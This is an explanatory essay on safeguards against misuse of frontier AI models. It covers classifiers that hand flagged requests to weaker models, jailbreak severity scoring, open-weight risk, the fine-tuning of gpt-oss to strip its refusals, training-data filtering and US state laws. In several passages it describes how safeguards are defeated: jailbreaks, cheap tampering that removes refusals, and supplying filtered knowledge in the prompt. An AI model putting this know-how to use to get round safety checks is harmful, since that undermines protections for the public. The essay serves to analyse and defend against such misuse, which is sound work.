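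The classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Blocking distillation also guards against misuse in the other two areas, because a developer could release a model distilled from Fable 5 without any safeguards. The system tells the user whenever it switches to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

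The biology classifier was especially broad at launch. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer confident this was enough, because newer models could help a well-funded group with real laboratory research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom, as an example of how medicine and dangerous biology overlap. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology at first and planned to relax the rules later.

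Telling users about a handover also helps attackers, because it shows them which requests the classifier catches. Anthropic initially hid another set of safeguards, meant to stop people using Fable 5 to develop competing models. The blogger Willison (2026) quoted the company's explanation that these would make the model less effective without notifying the user, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon reversed its decision to hide them. In a statement that thezvi reproduced, it explained that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to build because attackers can't probe them so easily, but called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know they are getting a worse answer have no reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic later published a list of the harms that its cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent.

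### Where to set the threshold

A developer has to decide how readily a classifier should flag requests. Suppose a service receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier scores each request between 0 and 1.

| Block scores above | Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | Extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one caught |
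|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 50 | n/a |
| 0.7 | 20 | 200 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 800 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3,000 | about 367 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

Each step down the table catches more harmful requests, but the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught rises rapidly. If the developer considers one missed harmful request as bad as 1,000 refusals of harmless ones, it should choose 0.3, because the last step blocks 3,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches.

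Handing flagged requests to a weaker model changes this calculation, because the user still gets an answer. If a handover is only a quarter as bad for an honest user as a refusal, one missed harmful request is as bad as 4,000 handovers, and the stricter setting of 0.1 becomes the better choice.

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any of its earlier models. In the company's view, this also helps because someone who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was probably harmless anyway. However, a jailbreak that makes a plainly dangerous request look entirely innocent can cross the whole margin at once.

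Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, a developer has to improve the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related handovers fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

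Fable 5.1, which followed in September, relaxed the cybersecurity rules as well. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone may use the model to find flaws in software. Opus models still handle requests to write exploits, attack a system to test its defenses, or scan compiled programs for flaws. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, and the classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

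These restrictions measurably reduce performance even for ordinary programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 completing the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 on this test.

The design has lasted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again describes one underlying model. Fable is open to all users, while Mythos is available to organizations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's Astra also uses classifiers for the public and sets looser limits for vetted security researchers.

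### Several imperfect layers

A classifier doesn't have to catch everything if other safeguards catch what it misses. Sharma and colleagues compare their system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

The benefit depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If instead half of the attacks that get past the first layer also get past the second, and half of those get past the third, 25 in 1,000 get through, even though each layer still misses 10% when tested alone.

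Layers of safeguards are likely to fail together. Attackers design their attempts to beat the whole system, so an attack that gets past one safeguard is more likely than a random one to get past the others. Classifiers trained on examples from the same constitution also share its gaps, so if its rules leave out a dangerous topic, adding another such classifier is unlikely to help.

Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of checks on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system. Two separate classifiers tended to give high and low scores to the same exchanges. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less often, even though the researchers had trained them on similar data. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and it took less computation. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding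 another of the same kind.

However, the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The researchers chose each score's weight using the same exchanges on which they measured success. They also tested a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker could look for requests that get past both the probe and the classifier.

A two-stage system also offers less protection than one might expect from two checks. The separate classifier runs only if the probe has flagged the exchange, so an attacker who gets past the probe never encounters it. The second stage mostly reduces false positives. To keep false negatives low, the developer has to set the probe's threshold low enough to flag almost every attack.

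Some failures come from the surrounding software, even when the classifier works correctly. In the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues then found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens. A developer therefore needs to test the complete service as well as each classifier.

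Log review differs most from the other layers, but customers dislike having their data stored. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which businesses keep the data on their own cloud servers and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Anthropic describes the planned system as state-of-the-art at preventing misuse, but it relies on the customer's staff to investigate possible misconduct by their colleagues.

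### When a jailbreak matters

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. With its classifiers, it aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Since some jailbreaks will probably still work, developers and governments need a way to judge how serious each one is. The lack of one became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

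Anthropic responded by proposing four criteria for assessing jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Capability gain is how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, allow. Breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with. Ease of weaponization is low if an attacker needs skill and many retries, and high if the jailbreak works on the first or second try. Discoverability is low if finding the technique takes specialist knowledge, and high if it is already online.

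On this view, a jailbreak is most dangerous when it scores high on all four. A jailbreak that helps a user find a flaw free tools would also find has little effect, even if it is widely known. One that helps with many kinds of attack but takes an expert weeks to reproduce is more serious, but the developer may have time to respond. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behavior and universal ones that unlock a whole class. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak being used against power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it confirms the severity.

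Scoring jailbreaks is a sensible correction to the idea that any bypass proves a safeguard worthless, but the scores can change quickly. Discoverability goes from low to high when one person posts the technique online, and others may then write software that makes it easy to use. An attacker might also combine several narrow jailbreaks. A developer that relies only on current scores could give low priority to a problem that becomes urgent the next day.

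Breadth is also a poor guide to some harms. Anthropic wrote the criteria for cyberattacks, which usually involve several steps. A jailbreak that only produced sexual images of real people would be as narrow as possible and still cause the full harm every time it worked. The companies drafting the standard also have a conflict of interest, because they sell the models it would apply to and a low score helps keep a product on the market. Outside testers can check some of the scores, especially capability gain, by giving the same task to other models.

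### Who benefits and who finds the flaws

Before the launch of Fable 5, about 200 organizations had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to SC Media. Wide release extended most of the model's abilities to anyone willing to pay. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in one day. Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. This example was chosen for a launch announcement, so it is weak evidence about the typical user, but it does show that some of the most valuable uses need none of the abilities that the classifiers block.

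Software security also benefits. Since Fable 5.1, a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program can use the model to look for flaws without first persuading Anthropic that the program is important. Attackers can search the same code, but they have to write the exploit without Fable's help. How much this favors defenders depends on how hard it is for attackers to write the exploit with other tools, and on how quickly the volunteer can fix the flaws the model finds.

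The classifiers also let a developer expand access more precisely than OpenAI could with GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at both harmful and useful tasks. Anthropic gave the public the full model for most purposes from the first day, then opened particular topics as its classifiers improved. Anthropic still holds the weights, so it can close a topic again if that topic turns out to be dangerous.

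Another argument is that public use exposes flaws that private testing misses. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks. It had already trained a new classifier in response to the bypass that prompted the government's restrictions, but this classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

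Public release gives malicious users the same chance to find flaws, and those users have no reason to report what they find. Developers can also learn much without releasing a model publicly. They can pay outsiders to attack it before launch, and they can measure false positives by running a new classifier on an existing model's traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did. But people may ask a more capable model different questions, and no group of hired testers is as varied as the public.

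Anthropic estimated that waiting for much more progress on biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. The delay would have been a real but temporary loss for Stripe's engineers, whereas an attacker who got past the classifiers during that time might do irreversible damage. The case for early release therefore depends less on how many people benefit than on how well the classifiers work on the first day.

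## The case for open weights and for safeguards that survive download

Vetting and classifiers both work only while the developer controls the weights. Supporters of open-weight release don't want safety to depend mainly on either. They argue that the model is the wrong place to stop most misuse, and that restricting access to it hurts defenders, researchers and ordinary users more than it hurts attackers. Some also hope that developers can build safeguards into the weights, so that some protection survives a download.

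### Marginal risk in six steps

A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyze threats. One of its examples is an attacker who uses an open-weight model to search software for flaws automatically.

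1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to groups that work for a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code, companies pay people who report flaws, and layered security can stop one flaw from exposing a whole system.
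4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with such a model. They also doubted that the host of a closed model could reliably tell a malicious search from a legitimate one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzer.
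6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically favor attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Applying the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent gave the opposite result, because users could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person. The method can therefore support arguments against open weights as well as for them.

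They also used it to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. As they pointed out, this doesn't make those studies wrong. The studies alone don't show that open-weight models increase the risk, but the gaps in their analysis don't show that the models are safe either.

The low estimate for software flaws reflects evidence from early 2024, which has since changed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Anyone repeating the analysis would have to redo the fourth step. The better tools that defenders were assumed to have now give them a head start of a few months.

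Even a complete analysis wouldn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and cannot cover harms nobody has thought of.

### Defenses where attacks land

In the March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, two of the same researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that safety depends mostly on how and where people use a model, and that the model usually lacks this information.

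Their main example is phishing. An email that tells an employee to open an attachment before a deadline looks like ordinary office mail. The harmful part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the attacker never has to show the model. A developer could reliably prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Mail scanners and lists of malicious addresses can check the link in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

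Wybitul starts from the same problem and concludes that developers should check who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put most defenses, including those in biology, at what they call attack surfaces, the places where attackers use a model's output. They thought information about pathogens was easy to find online and that the hard parts of making a weapon were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. Most questions along the way would be about ordinary biology, so a model that could never help make a weapon would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

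Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual imagery of children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it makes sense for a model to refuse to produce it. A model cannot determine whether an adult shown in a sexual image consented, but refusing all nudity hinders honest users far less than refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that closed models have an advantage, because a host can review an account's history and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. As of 2024, developers had published little evidence of how well these measures worked.

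*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts several of these points but rejects the general claim, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. This seems right, and the choice should depend on how good the defenses outside the model are. A large email provider can block a phishing campaign for all its customers at once. Defenses are weaker for hospitals, whose software can't all be updated together, and against pathogens, because the defenses that remain once one is spreading are slow and very expensive.

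Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defenses outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of it, but they know of no legal tool that would make them.

### Who gains from wide availability

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, applies a similar argument to hacking abilities. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws, so the result depends on who adopts it faster and uses it better. Saxe expects defenders to win because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, which they can check before releasing it.

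Defenders may also have more to gain from AI than attackers do. Saxe thinks a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants with traditional techniques, so AI adds little to what it can do. Defenders, in Saxe's view, are losing and have a strong reason to change. Saxe also points out that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for a few years without transforming how attackers work.

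Saxe recommends making the advanced security abilities of closed models widely available, while monitoring use, detecting abuse and responding to it quickly. Attackers are unlikely to rely on services where dedicated teams watch for them, since they can take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it further for hacking. Restricting closed models would therefore mostly hurt defenders.

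The argument for open weights has more to do with China. Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capabilities that nobody can monitor. But if American companies leave this market, businesses and public services will run Chinese models that execute commands on their servers, which Saxe considers a much greater danger. Saxe also doesn't believe restriction could stop capabilities from spreading, because that would require more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on other issues.

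The claim that AI adds little for attackers is the most doubtful part of this case. It may be true of the best teams, but a model that gives beginners some of those teams' skills increases the number of people who can carry out a serious attack. Having many defenders also helps less than one might expect, because each organization has to fix its own systems. The weaknesses that Saxe most wants fixed include administrator pages open to the internet, missing multi-factor authentication and software with known flaws. Organizations have known how to fix these for years, so a shortage of capable models is probably not the main obstacle. The absence of a crisis by July 2026 is better evidence about older models than about Mythos, which few people had been able to use.

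### Benefits for users and the problem of recall

UK AISI stresses the dangers of open weights but also acknowledges their benefits. One is privacy, because an organization can run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. A hospital that runs its own model, for example, does not have to accept the 30 days of data retention that came with Fable 5. Another benefit is that users can adapt the model to a particular task.

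A downloaded model also stays the same, whereas the developer of a hosted model can alter or retire it at any time. Kapoor and colleagues note that retiring closed models has made some scientific studies impossible to repeat.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as other users. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run in UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

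Finally, some research, including part of UK AISI's safety work, requires the weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that answering many questions, such as how a model acquires its biases, also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't publish.

The main objection is that nobody can undo a release. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists what a developer can still do afterward. The developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, and can publish a safer model in the hope that people will switch. Neither measure affects the copies people already have.

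Users can also remove the safeguards that come with the weights. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals with little effort. Some users weaken safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards withstand changes to a model, notes that even harmless further training can destabilize them. Developers often test only the original model, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are.

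According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated attackers. But one capable person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered weights with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer therefore needs to know before release how dangerous an attacker could make the weights. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's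 own training systems, which few attackers could match.

Further training easily removed the model's refusals, bringing the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, the researchers then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, some of which a novice could not have put together. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

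The biology training raised the altered gpt-oss's scores on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model.

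Training gpt-oss to hack achieved very little. No version of the model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it assumed a well-resourced attacker. It also compared the altered model with unaltered versions of rival open-weight models, which probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

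The result will become less reassuring with time, because anyone who kept a copy of the model can apply better methods later. Wallace and colleagues tested the attacks they could think of in 2025, with fairly simple software around the model. Even so, few developers test this much. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

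The decision to release gpt-oss relied partly on marginal risk, since another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, but after ten releases the best available model scores 30 points higher. Developers therefore also have to assess how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

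### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

A developer could also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a user who removes the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. OpenAI partly did this for gpt-oss by cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without this cut, and saw no substantial effect on gpt-oss's biology scores.

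More thorough filtering works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training, they flagged documents containing at least two terms common in texts about dangerous biology, then used a small classifier to choose which of these to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

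The researchers tested the filtered models with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. They then tried to train the models on the missing material. Even after 10,000 training steps (each step updates the weights once) on about 300 million tokens, the models substantially resisted learning it. They resisted for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

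One of those later safeguards is circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. The table compares it with filtering.

| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on dangerous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Trains the model on ordinary Wikipedia text | Resists | Fails quickly |
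| Supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Trains the model, then supplies the knowledge | Fails | Fails |

The third row shows the main limit of filtering. A model that never learned a fact can still use it after reading it, so an attacker could supply scientific papers or let the model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that people who can find the papers could read them without a model. But novices may not understand what they find, and explaining difficult texts is one of the things language models do best. When an attacker uses only one kind of attack, each safeguard covers the other's weakness, but the combination still failed when the researchers trained the model and then supplied the knowledge.

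Running 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle either. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that this kind of tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right training material may be much harder. The dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and creating truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who lack that expertise, who are also the people a model would help most.

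The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, so the method's effectiveness on leading models is uncertain. Still, the alternatives look worse. One is unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant forms of unlearning withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods. Researchers are also looking for safeguards with mathematical guarantees, but have not yet demonstrated them on models as large as the leading ones.

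### Filtering a skill

Hacking is harder to filter out of a model than biology, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced the model in October 2026 and released its weights in early November. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general programming skills.

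Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, so the filter doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Without the filter, the score would have risen by about 57 points, and the filter prevented only about a sixth of that rise.

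The filtering may also have come too late in training to do more. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the start. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how quickly further training would restore the missing ability.

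Filtering training data will probably reduce models' hacking ability only modestly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. It seems to work badly for general tendencies, and models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Hacking requires some specialized knowledge, but also programming, persistence and the ability to use tools, which developers are trying to improve. The failures of gpt-oss came more from a lack of general competence than from a lack of security knowledge. As models get better at long programming tasks, they will probably get better at hacking even if their training data never mentions it.

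A developer could filter more aggressively, but the model would probably lose some of the programming ability that customers want. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Removing more of a model's hacking skills would also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

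Durable safeguards therefore suit rare, specialized knowledge, such as parts of virology, much better than dual-use skills. For hacking, the developer's main decision is still whether to publish the weights at all. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, and filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to below it.

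This uses marginal risk as a rule for release. It has the weakness that Wallace and colleagues described, because the frontier rises with every new model. Moonshot also points out that K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, but attackers can't download those models.

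## The case for binding safety requirements, and what the law demands

Moonshot wrote its own rule about the frontier of hacking ability, and it can abandon that rule whenever a rival publishes something stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise decided for themselves how widely to release Fable and Astra. Supporters of binding requirements think developers shouldn't make the final decision on such matters. They argue that competition rewards weak safeguards, that outsiders cannot check what developers claim, and that one careless release can undo the benefit of everyone else's caution.

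### Why developers may choose badly

Running safeguards costs money and drives away some customers. Suppose that two rival developers would each earn $100 million. Filtering costs a developer $5 million, and if only one of them filters, customers worth $20 million move to the other. A developer that doesn't filter can expect to pay $10 million for the harm its model causes, while the victims bear the rest. The table shows the first developer's profit.

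| | Rival filters | Rival does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| First developer filters | $95 million | $75 million |
| First developer does not filter | $110 million | $90 million |

The first developer earns $15 million more by not filtering, whatever its rival does. If both reason this way and neither filters, each earns $90 million instead of the $95 million they would each earn if both filtered, and the public is less safe. A legal penalty would change their decision only if its expected cost, given the chance of escaping it, was more than $15 million.

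Real developers have other motives, since some customers will pay for safety and a scandal can cost more than losing a few sales. But their policies also allow for competitive pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents in which twelve developers explain how they manage severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them judge their safeguards against those of competitors. If another company released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

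The same study illustrates how little outsiders can do about a broken promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. An early draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's hacking limits, and the final version of the framework, published a month after the model, omitted them.

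The third argument is that attackers can choose which model to use. If nine hosts block 99% of harmful requests and a tenth blocks half, attackers will go to the tenth. Voluntary promises don't reach every developer. When Stelling and colleagues checked, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the safety frameworks they had pledged to publish at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never made the pledge.

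### Replies to the case for mandates

Opponents reply that lawmakers understand the technology too poorly to write good rules, and that the rules will soon be out of date. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, says that early measures may prove useless, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. According to the Daily Herald, Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois law, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning them. But regulators learned much of what they know about those technologies from accidents, and they may not be able to learn this way from an engineered pandemic.

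The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure developers can work out before training begins. But this threshold can become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so a model below the threshold next year may be as dangerous as one above it today. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

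Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the burden on small developers by exempting them. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups, but attackers can misuse a model whatever its developer's revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

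The hardest objection to answer is that a national law may not reach a foreign laboratory, and no law can recall a file people have already downloaded. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A regulator could fine a foreign company with an office in New York, but would struggle to collect from one with no business there. The main duties also don't apply to an American company that only hosts a foreign model, because they fall on whoever trained it.

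This objection greatly weakens the argument about careless releases, since attackers can turn to the most careless developer's models if the law doesn't cover that developer. It weakens the other two arguments less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another under American law, and their best models are still ahead of those anyone can download. Rules that bind these companies can at least protect that lead.

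### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require large developers to publish a plan and follow it. None of these laws requires a developer to vet users, withhold weights or run classifiers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for most duties; January 1, 2028, for the plan and audits |
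| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to describe how it identifies dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. The developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers.

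The duty to follow the published plan gives voluntary safeguards some legal force. If a developer promises in its plan to run classifiers on biology requests, it can be fined for switching them off. But a developer can reduce this risk by promising less, and it can change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Under SB 53, releasing a model's weights is a form of deployment, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying". The developer of a large open-weight model therefore has the same duties as the host of a closed one. The law doesn't forbid releasing weights, and its security provision covers only weights the developer has kept private.

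All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out sexual images of real people, which other laws address. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who closely directs a model while it writes an exploit may fall outside the definition, even if the damage is enormous.

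The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, which resembles the marginal-risk argument for open weights. However, the public source cannot be a foundation model (the legal term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This restriction partly avoids the gradual rise in danger that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

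The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. In the example of the two competing developers, that fine would be far too small to make filtering the more profitable choice. The threat of publicity or a lawsuit by the attorney general may matter more.

### What lawmakers removed

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated the same companies more strictly than SB 53 does. In *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described SB 53 as a step back from direct mandates toward transparency. Legislators also weakened SB 53 by cutting its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a second California State Assembly analysis.

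New York came closer to regulating the safeguards themselves. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature first passed it, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also prohibited them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

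Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor agreed to a weaker law after pressure from the technology industry. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits both the requirement for appropriate safeguards and the prohibition.

The final law also omits a provision that affects the choice between restricting access and filtering use. The first bill covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Without that provision, a developer could copy many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one and stay below the law's threshold.

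The final law also requires fewer incident reports. The first bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law, like California's, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The state may therefore not learn that a dangerous model has been stolen until someone has been hurt. Developers also would not generally have to report a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause a catastrophe.

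Illinois restored some outside scrutiny with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, and which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and bars it from making payment depend on the findings. The auditor receives the unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

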